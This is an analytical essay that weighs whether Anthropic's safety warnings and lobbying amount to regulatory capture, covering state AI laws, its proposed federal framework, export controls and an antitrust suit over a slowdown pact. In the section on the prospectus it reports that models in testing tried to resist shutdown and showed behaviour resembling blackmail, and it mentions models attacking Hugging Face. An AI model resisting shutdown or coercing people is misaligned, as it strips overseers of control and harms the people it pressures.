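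He said Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He cited the exemption in SB 53 and the government testing Anthropic has advocated, which would be more rigorous for frontier models than for less advanced ones. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because of scaling laws, the regular improvement in models as developers put more computing power into them. He said open-weight models help only somewhat, since they shift power toward whoever has the most chips.

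If Amodei is right about scaling laws, leaving AI alone won't keep it decentralised, which seriously weakens Baker and Sacks's argument. But Anthropic would then be one of the few companies gaining power, so it matters a great deal whether the rules it proposes would "institutionally constrain" those companies, as Amodei promised. The bill that leaked two months later would have done little to constrain them.

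Amodei said in July that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In his reply to Baker, he supported testing these models as they approach the frontier, and he understood that the Trump administration planned to do so. But Benzinga reported that the White House had told companies earlier that month that it would exempt open-weight models from its tests. Amodei therefore wanted a stricter rule for these competing models than the government did, although he wanted Claude to be tested too.

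### The race to the top and the case for warnings

Critics often ask why people who fear AI would build it. Amodei answers that a careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

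This is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, but Amodei names no practice or company. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the strategy's benefits don't justify this acceleration. He argues that rivals respond to Anthropic by racing on capabilities as well as on safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate. He also worries that some job candidates praise a practice mainly to seem like a good fit for Anthropic.

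Jack Clark explained why the company talks about danger in the October 2025 essay that provoked Sacks. He called advanced AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and wrote that people could learn to live with it only by first acknowledging what it is. He concluded that AI companies should be open about what they are building and listen to the public's fears, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. In September 2026 Clark described slowing AI as a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026). In such a problem, everyone might prefer that all the companies slow down, but each loses by slowing down alone. A company that won't stop by itself then has a reason to alarm governments, which could make everyone slow down.

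Amodei's own reason has more to do with trust. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reported that he told Baker ordinary people suspect the industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and that an advertisement promising a cure for cancer wouldn't change their minds. He said that honesty about risks is right in itself and may also be better for a company's credibility. That is a fair defence, but in making it Amodei concedes that Anthropic could benefit from its warnings.

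### Scott Alexander's three arguments

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular among people who worry about AI, made the most direct attack on the cynical view. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) lists three theories about why companies issue the warnings: to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to capture regulation. He considers all three "clearly false".

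He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. His main evidence is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to be given higher priority.

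These figures make it very hard to believe that AI companies invented the fear. They don't show that outsiders are "just as concerned", because Alexander gives no matching figure for company staff. The question, as he quotes it, also sets no deadline, so a researcher who expects a catastrophe in 2150 counts the same as Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who fears one within a decade.

Wording also affects the answers. In the 2023 round of the survey, Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in three slightly different ways, and the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51%. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted that year took part, so the results may overrepresent people who were already worried.

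Alexander adds that two of the three scientists known as the "godfathers of AI", Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so his example is better evidence that people will give up a job over the danger than it is that outsiders share the fear.

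The second argument is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Alexander cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation between Amodei, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with superintelligence. Amodei didn't yet work in technology at the time. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could cooperate.

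This is Alexander's best argument, because nobody would have invented a fear in 2013 to sell shares in 2026. But Amodei could have believed in the danger for thirteen years and started exaggerating it once he had a company to promote. The record is also evidence of his view of AI, not of why he prefers one law to another. Sacks, who once allowed that Anthropic's motive might be ideological, could accept the whole record without withdrawing his criticism.

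Finally, Alexander says that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events since September give him some support, because they include political reactions that a sensible marketing department would not plan for. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, Senator Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, and Sacks said the share sale "must be paused" while someone investigated, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

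But the sale went ahead and broke the record, so the warnings have hurt Anthropic less than one might expect. The argument also counts only against a deliberate plan. Even without one, Anthropic's staff could gradually have come to think that the world needs a careful company in the lead, because people find it easier to believe things that benefit them.

Two weeks later, Alexander (2026) argued in *Against SURA* that if a global pause proves impossible, companies that take the danger seriously should be as far ahead as possible, so that they can use their lead for safety research. This gives him a reason to want Anthropic to keep its reputation, though anyone can check what Amodei said in 2013.

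### Coxon's resignation and the prospectus

People wouldn't give up fortunes to make warnings that were only marketing. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity by leaving, according to Alexander, and he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of recklessness. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and that Hubinger said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. A company that wanted to sound both powerful and responsible would be unlikely to advertise the lack of such a plan.

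People viewed Coxon's post more than 100 million times, compared with about 1 million views for a similar resignation from Anthropic in February. Lichtenberg warned against treating the post's reach as evidence that Coxon was right, since public anger about data centres had already made people receptive to it.

The resignation is strong evidence that researchers at Anthropic are afraid, but it is more awkward for the company's leaders. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares complains that Amodei changed the subject when Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether AI could kill all humans. Soares co-wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Amodei said that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Amodei also described the chance of things going wrong as "not all that high", although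 he has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%.

Soares's criticism of Amodei's honesty is fair. But Amodei's answer also counts against the view that he sells fear, because Cooper had given him a chance to frighten a large audience. He sounds more like an executive trying not to frighten investors two months before a share sale.

Anthropic is blunter in its prospectus, where it says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It adds that in testing its own models have tried to resist shutdown and shown "behavior resembling blackmail", and that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people seeking chemical or biological weapons, as DMNews reported.

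American securities law lets investors sue if a prospectus contains an important false statement or omits something important. An investor who loses money can sue over a danger the company hid, but would find it very hard to show that an exaggerated danger caused the loss. The law therefore gives Anthropic a reason to include the warning about humanity whether or not its executives believe it, although people sometimes argue that the warning must be sincere because lying would be expensive. In the warning, Anthropic also reports other people's concerns without adopting them as its own view.

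The statements about tests are better evidence because they describe things that either happened or didn't, and inventing them would expose Anthropic to lawsuits and contradiction by its own staff. They support the claim that its models sometimes behave dangerously in experiments, which is much weaker than the claim that AI might end humanity.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers and users intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the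 company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how long the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, so training should start from a better position in January.

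Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland expects this to do more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. All these delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thought could greatly reduce the risk.

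A small benefit to the world doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, because one company acting alone can't do much about an industry-wide race. The delay's cost to Anthropic is more relevant. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, a six-week delay would have cost the company about $750 million in sales, based on August's rate of $65 billion a year. A company that didn't care about safety would be unlikely to give that up, but a company worth more than $1 trillion can afford to.

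Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan, although rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption may have contributed. If investors see a delay as a sign of strength, announcing one is weaker evidence that Anthropic is making a sacrifice.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much work has stopped. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could answer the question by publishing how Anthropic used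 its computers in those six weeks.

### Commercial use and timing

Critics outside the United States also argue that Anthropic's warnings work as advertising. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's military work, cybersecurity projects and policy advocacy as building a "safety narrative" that strengthens its position in the market. They may well have that effect, because businesses that handle sensitive data have good reason to prefer a supplier known for caution. But those businesses would have the same reason even if every warning were honest.

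The physicist and safety campaigner Max Tegmark makes a more damaging accusation. In a post quoted by DMNews, he says that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement while boasting to prospective investors that it is the company's "competitive advantage". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts the company's safety branding with what it calls a reckless attempt to build self-improving AI. Even if Tegmark's account of the investor meetings is accurate, both of Anthropic's claims could be true, and its executives could believe both. But a company that profits from a technology it considers dangerous has a strong reason to keep deciding that the danger is still manageable.

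The timing of Anthropic's warnings looks suspicious at first. Bloomberg noted that Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development only days after filing confidentially for its listing in June. That week, an academic at Trinity College Dublin dismissed an Anthropic warning as a "clever marketing trick" (Brennan, 2026). Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September, two months before the listing.

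There are other explanations for the later warnings. Amodei says he changed his mind over the summer because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Employees of rival companies were alarmed too. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI research if necessary. Those who worked for Anthropic's competitors had no reason to help sell its shares.

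Amodei's message about jobs moved in the opposite direction. Ma reported that by August he had toned down his forecast about entry-level jobs and was calling AI a multiplier of output. OpenAI's Sam Altman had made a similar change, Ma wrote, as both companies headed for listings. A cynic can explain the louder warnings about extinction as hype and the softer ones about jobs as reassurance for investors. Because that explanation fits both changes, it is hard to disprove, and the timing shouldn't count for much on its own.

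Amodei and his colleagues probably believe that AI could be catastrophic. The 2013 conversation and the resignations are hard to explain otherwise. There is much less evidence that this belief has governed what Anthropic does when caution is expensive.

### Why sincerity would not settle the question of capture

Sincere fear doesn't rule out the self-interested intent that Carpenter and Moss require, because an executive can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Amodei might support mandatory testing because he is frightened, yet prefer the version of the test that Claude already passes because it serves Anthropic's interests.

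Decisions where safety and profit conflict are more useful evidence of sincerity. In his 2025 statement, Amodei said Anthropic was the only frontier company to restrict sales of its AI services to companies under Chinese control, giving up significant short-term revenue. The restriction is some evidence of principle, although it also keeps Claude from Chinese competitors. The leaked bill is evidence against Anthropic's sincerity, because it made a dangerous model hard to block, and a blocking power that was easier to use would have put Anthropic's own sales at risk.

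Sincere fear can even strengthen the motive for capture. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley, gave the example of a company that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. That company would see a law that held back its rivals as a safety measure, and its leaders would push harder for it the more frightened they were. They might also seek a larger advantage than a purely greedy company would.

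Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to this reasoning in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), his reply to Alexander. He compares thoughtful people who want the responsible companies to get there first with people who openly want their own side to dominate. He thinks their plans are almost the same despite the very different tone, because each group believes it is the good one and should therefore speed up. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) similarly argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated.

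In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still doesn't want him to set the pace of AI development. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race while its chief executive proposed rules for it. Even an honest competitor in that position would struggle to judge which rules were fair. If Amodei retired, the laws he had helped to write would still benefit or burden the same companies.

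## Whether the rules Anthropic supports would hold back its rivals

A law can raise a rival's costs only if the rival has to obey it, so the capture charge depends heavily on which developers each law covers. Legislators usually decide that by a developer's revenue or spending and by the computing power it used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $14 million if the chip rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million.

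These are the main rules on which Anthropic has taken a position:

| Rule | Main requirements | Who has to comply | What Anthropic did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plan, ability to shut models down, yearly audit | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train | Sought amendments, then gave qualified approval | The governor vetoed it |
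| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety framework, incident reports | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Endorsed it | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Published safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same companies as SB 53 | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final one | Takes effect in January 2027 |
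| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Risk reports, yearly independent audits | Large frontier developers | Lobbied for it | Became law in July 2026 |
| Massachusetts Senate bill | Outside evaluation every four months | Large developers | Lobbied for it | Still under debate |
| Advanced AI Framework (2026) | Testing, outside evaluation, power to block models | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP with either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Wrote it | A proposal to Congress |

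### California's two bills

In its first letter on SB 1047, in July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill only if legislators changed it. The company wanted the state to punish developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand, and it objected to a new regulatory agency. The legislature then dropped the agency and much of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. In August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. Lansing's statement that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 is therefore fair for the original bill but not for the amended version.

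The changes eased the bill's requirements for every large developer, including OpenAI and Google, so they gave Anthropic no obvious advantage over either company. They fit the safety advocates' complaint much better than the conservatives' complaint.

The bill protected start-ups by covering only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Much of the technology industry had fought the bill "with all their might" despite its narrow scope, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. Large companies would have had little reason to oppose it if they had expected it to shield them from competition by start-ups.

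SB 53 is milder. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish basic information when it releases the model and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it may not retaliate against whistleblowers. A company that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to these larger companies.

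In his August reply to Baker, Amodei said that SB 53 completely exempts companies below the revenue threshold. That is slightly wrong, because a small company that trains a very large model still has some duties. But those duties amount to a few documents a year, and the law sets no fine for neglecting them.

Anthropic first suggested a much lower threshold. Its 2025 proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, gave $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending as examples. California's legislators set the threshold at $500 million in revenue and left out spending. A mid-sized challenger was therefore better off under the law than it would have been under Anthropic's figures, although the company had invited start-ups to comment on them.

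The most useful evidence for the capture charge is Anthropic's own explanation of why SB 53 is valuable. Anthropic wrote that the law formalises practices "that responsible labs already voluntarily follow" and stops labs from quietly abandoning them as competition grows. A company that already published its safety framework had little new to do, while a large rival that hadn't published one had to start. Schachtel's fixed-cost argument leaves out this advantage, which is small here because SB 53 mostly requires companies to write things down and doesn't make them wait for approval to release a model.

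### New York, Illinois and five other states

The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act covered developers that had spent $100 million on computing, whatever their revenue, and banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark complained on X in June 2025 that the bill was so broad it might endanger smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53, adding the $500 million revenue threshold and dropping the ban on risky releases. The amendments exempted challengers below that threshold and also freed Anthropic from the bill's strictest duty, so Clark's complaint could have been meant to protect smaller companies or Anthropic itself.

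Illinois went further than California or New York. Its law requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to Edinger (2026) in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, Northern Public Radio reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Schachtel had attacked the idea of compulsory audits in a newspaper two months before Illinois adopted a version of them.

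Reed (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’* that critics of the Illinois law said it harms innovation and "picks winners". Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Pritzker said Congress had failed to pass a similar law because many of its members were "captive to special interests". Both sides were alleging capture, but they disagreed about whether it usually leads to laws being passed or blocked.

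Amodei says that after SB 53 passed, Anthropic also lobbied for bills stronger than California's in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. By the time of his June 2026 essay, the regular legislative sessions had ended in all of these states except Massachusetts, but he listed only California, New York and Illinois as states where Anthropic had helped to pass laws. In Utah the obstacle was the White House, which told legislators in February that it was categorically opposed to HB 286, probably the bill Amodei had in mind. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish public safety and child protection plans.

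The Massachusetts bill is a better test of whom such laws help. It would require three outside evaluations a year, where Illinois requires one audit, and The Information reported that Anthropic disagreed with OpenAI and Google over it. If evaluations protected all the leading companies from newcomers, OpenAI and Google should have supported the bill. Anthropic may expect the bill to give it an advantage over those two companies, because it was quicker to let outside evaluators in. It may also just be willing to pay for something they would rather avoid. Three evaluations a year would cost companies of this size very little, so Anthropic would gain an advantage only if the evaluations delayed or embarrassed OpenAI and Google more often than Anthropic.

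### Amodei's account of his own part

In a post on 7 December, Amodei described how closely he had worked on these laws and admitted he had not read the leaked federal bill. The post ran to more than 2,200 words and had drawn almost 1.9 million views by the next day, 凤凰网 reported. He was responding to Charlie Bullock, who had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety legislation and that people should now judge them by what they did.

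Amodei said he had thought Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that all of them detested the bill. He personally wrote several alternative structures for it, discussed them with its sponsor, developed one with Anthropic's lawyers, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. He believed Anthropic had played a key part in Illinois passing the strongest AI law in the country. He said he would lobby in person for strong rules in the states and in Washington in the coming months.

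Many readers of the post were furious. Alexey Fateev asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American law, and concluded that everything Amodei did was meant to give Anthropic more power and control over who could develop AI. Some said Amodei wanted strict rules to suppress open-weight models that threatened Anthropic's business. EconoTimes reported similar suspicions, along with Sacks's warning that safeguards for advanced systems could burden small companies and independent developers most.

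Fateev asks a good question about who should write laws, and the answer would matter even if every clause Amodei wrote had favoured start-ups. But the post is weak evidence that Anthropic holds back its rivals. The one set of amendments he described in detail eased a bill's requirements for all of the big companies, and the bill failed anyway. The post matters more for what it establishes about his influence, since accusers no longer have to guess whether he was involved.

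### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

The laws passed so far are compromises among many people, so Anthropic's own proposal is better evidence of what it wants. The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's June essay, covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A company would have to do the following:

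- publish a safety framework and certify every year that it had followed it
- publish a report on its models' risks at least every six months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days
- give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models and let the evaluator publish a review
- protect its models from theft and test those defences regularly

A government agency could seek fines against companies that fail to evaluate models or report incidents, and the fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic also set out several ways to let the agency block dangerous models and left the choice to legislators.

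Several details of the framework count against the idea that Anthropic designed it to burden others. Fines that grow with revenue would fall hardest on the largest companies. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, much as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors. Government or pooled money could pay for the work. The leaked October bill, which Anthropic's staff described as a translation of the framework, let evaluators certify themselves, which is harder to explain given these safeguards.

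The coverage rules Anthropic supports are less generous to challengers than those in SB 53. Anthropic set the computing threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's, and brought back the $1 billion spending test that California had left out. A company must meet both conditions to be covered, so a small company that spends $14 million on training is still exempt. But a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales, which escapes most of SB 53, would have to comply in full.

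This makes sense for safety, because a model's ability to help someone make a virus doesn't depend on whether its developer has customers. But laboratories that can spend $1 billion a year before they have much revenue are also the newcomers most likely to catch up with Anthropic. Amodei's claim that Anthropic tries to favour smaller competitors is true of companies far below the frontier, but much less true of these laboratories.

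### Who would pay

Three examples show how the thresholds work. The first is Anthropic at its August revenue pace. The second is a hypothetical start-up that sells a coding tool built on Claude and has never trained a large model. The third is a hypothetical new AI lab that has raised several billion dollars, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, and just begun to sell it.

The costs below are assumptions, because neither California nor Anthropic has published compliance costs for such companies. Full compliance with SB 53 costs $20 million a year, enough for 40 specialists at $500,000 each, and the lighter duties cost $1 million. Anthropic's framework costs $50 million because it adds outside evaluators, more testing and tighter security.

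| | Anthropic | Start-up using Claude | New laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $65 billion | $30 million | $50 million |
| AI research spending | Well over $1 billion | $5 million | $2 billion |
| Duties under SB 53 | Full | None | Light |
| Cost of SB 53 | $20 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.03% | 0% | 2% |
| Cost of Anthropic's framework | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
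| Share of revenue | 0.08% | 0% | 100% |

The start-up pays none of the cost of SB 53 directly. If Anthropic passed the whole cost on to customers in proportion to their bills, a start-up that spends $10 million a year on Claude would pay about $3,000 more. Schachtel's seven engineers and Miller's ten-person company are in the same position or a safer one.

The new laboratory spends a far larger share of its revenue on compliance than Anthropic does, even under SB 53, and under the framework its bill of $50 million would equal its entire sales. Revenue is a poor measure for a company funded by investors, so these shares are weak evidence that the rules would hold back a rival by raising its costs. The laboratory spends $2 billion a year on research, so the bill would add 2.5% to its costs. Investors who have accepted losses of nearly $2 billion are unlikely to withdraw over that, and computing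 power remains a much higher barrier than compliance.

Delay could hurt the laboratory more than paperwork would. If an agency held up the laboratory's first important model for three months, the laboratory would still spend about $500 million on research while earning almost nothing. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models in the meantime. SB 53 gives the state no power to impose such a delay, but Anthropic's framework might allow one, depending on which version of the blocking power Congress chose. Critics would therefore do better to focus on that power than on the cost of audits.

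OpenAI and Google would pay about the same as Anthropic under either set of rules, and both can afford it.

### Open-weight models

Amodei says he has never wanted a ban on open-weight models and only wants them tested as they approach the frontier. The wording of the Advanced AI Framework shows that a neutral test could still affect open-weight models differently than closed ones.

The agency would judge each model's risk after taking its safeguards into account. Suppose Anthropic and an open-weight developer train equally capable models that can both explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic runs Claude on computers it controls, so it can filter the answers and ban customers who try to get round the filter. Anyone who downloads the open model can strip out its safeguards in private. An honest evaluator could therefore pass Anthropic's model and fail the open one under the same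 standard.

In extreme cases, the framework would also let the agency make a developer restrict access to a model already in use, which an open-weight developer could not do.

The reply is that the rules treat the models differently because their risks really do differ. Drug regulators are stricter about medicines that patients take home than about those given only in hospitals, and people don't generally take this as evidence that hospitals have captured the regulators. Amodei argues that lighter tests for models behind the frontier would help open-weight developers, many of which are behind it. That is true as long as they stay behind, because an open model would face stricter tests the closer it came to competing with Claude on quality.

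A less noticed clause deals with distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation lets a challenger acquire some of a leading model's abilities for far less than they cost to develop. Anthropic wants large developers to watch for unauthorised distillation and report it to the government and to one another. The safety argument is that the copy can inherit a model's abilities without its safeguards. Still, of everything in the framework, this clause comes closest to a rule that commercial interests want and safety advocates have no reason to ask for. It would directly protect Anthropic's commercial lead even if the copied abilities were harmless. But it provides only for reports, and Anthropic can already forbid the practice in its terms of service.

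### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Amodei wants to keep and tighten these controls. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over particular chip sales, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location.

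Export controls have no exemption for small companies, so a Chinese start-up with ten employees faces the same ban as Alibaba. The controls therefore raise some rivals' costs far more directly than any audit would, and Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, which American businesses can use instead of Claude. If Nvidia can sell fewer chips in China, it also has more to sell to American buyers, and Anthropic is one of the largest. On this account, the controls help Anthropic by holding back Chinese competitors and easing its own shortage of computing power.

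The second benefit isn't special to Anthropic, because American start-ups and open-weight developers need chips too. The first is real, but the controls were made to hurt Chinese AI companies. Supporters of the controls, many of whom have no connection with Anthropic, want China to have less computing power for weapons and surveillance. Amodei wrote in November that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he gave this as a reason not to stop AI development altogether. People can reject that view of China, as Huang does, though he has an interest in doing so because Nvidia loses sales whenever the controls tighten.

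The best answer to the charge of capture is that Anthropic did not cause the chip export controls, though it may profit from them. When the Biden administration introduced them, Anthropic was a year old and had no product on sale. The company has also been unable to stop the government from loosening them in places. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

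### Slowing down together

Amodei's proposal to slow AI development is the hardest case, because it would have competitors agree to compete less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he set out three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

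Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step because it forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer. By June, Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let the companies talk. He wrote that officials should mediate or "at least enable" the talks, though they would not have to join them.

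He published the essay on 12 September, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him in public the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They say the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers get less for their money.

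Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination would need a waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Amodei's request helps Anthropic because a company that asks for permission has probably not yet made the deal, but it also shows that he knew a deal might be illegal.

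American courts don't infer an agreement merely because competitors act alike, and these companies had separate reasons to want a slower pace. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But three industry leaders who publicly accept a competitor's proposal have come closer to an agreement than companies that silently copy one another. The plaintiffs would still need to show the leaders agreed on something definite, such as a date or a limit, and the essay contained neither.

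If there was an agreement, good intentions might not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Court held that Congress had chosen competition, and that engineers could not override that choice based on their own view of what was safe.

Critics on both the left and the right opposed a waiver. Hanley and Rao, who criticise monopolies from the left, called the companies' request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which described the companies as seeking a broad exemption, not the narrow one in Amodei's essay. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal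 exemption but welcomed clearer guidance from regulators.

Some joint safety work may not need an antitrust exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a guide for the industry, that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests. Companies can, for example, ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a particular plan. That should be enough if they want to share a method of stopping models from helping with biological weapons. It is much less likely to be enough if they want to promise each other that nobody will release a better model before March. A waiver would matter for that kind of agreement, which also poses the greatest danger to competition.

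Such a promise could entrench the leaders or help challengers, depending on whom it binds. In August, Amodei said that Anthropic would prefer to limit only the very best models and leave alone the companies that are catching up, which would hurt the leaders and help challengers. If leaders with a six-month lead agreed to advance at half speed for a year, they would make six months' progress while a challenger made twelve and caught up.

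A month later he wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The two statements are compatible if he meant that no leader would lose ground to another leader. But once a challenger caught up, the limit would apply to it too, so it couldn't pass the leaders, and overtaking the leaders is how newcomers have usually won in technology. A slowdown would also let the leaders spend less on competing with one another. So Amodei's version would help challengers catch up but protect the leaders from being overtaken.

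The lawsuit doesn't settle whether the rules Anthropic supports would hold back its rivals, because its theory is about harm to subscribers. Under that theory, subscribers would get slower progress for the same monthly fee even if the slowdown helped every challenger in the industry.

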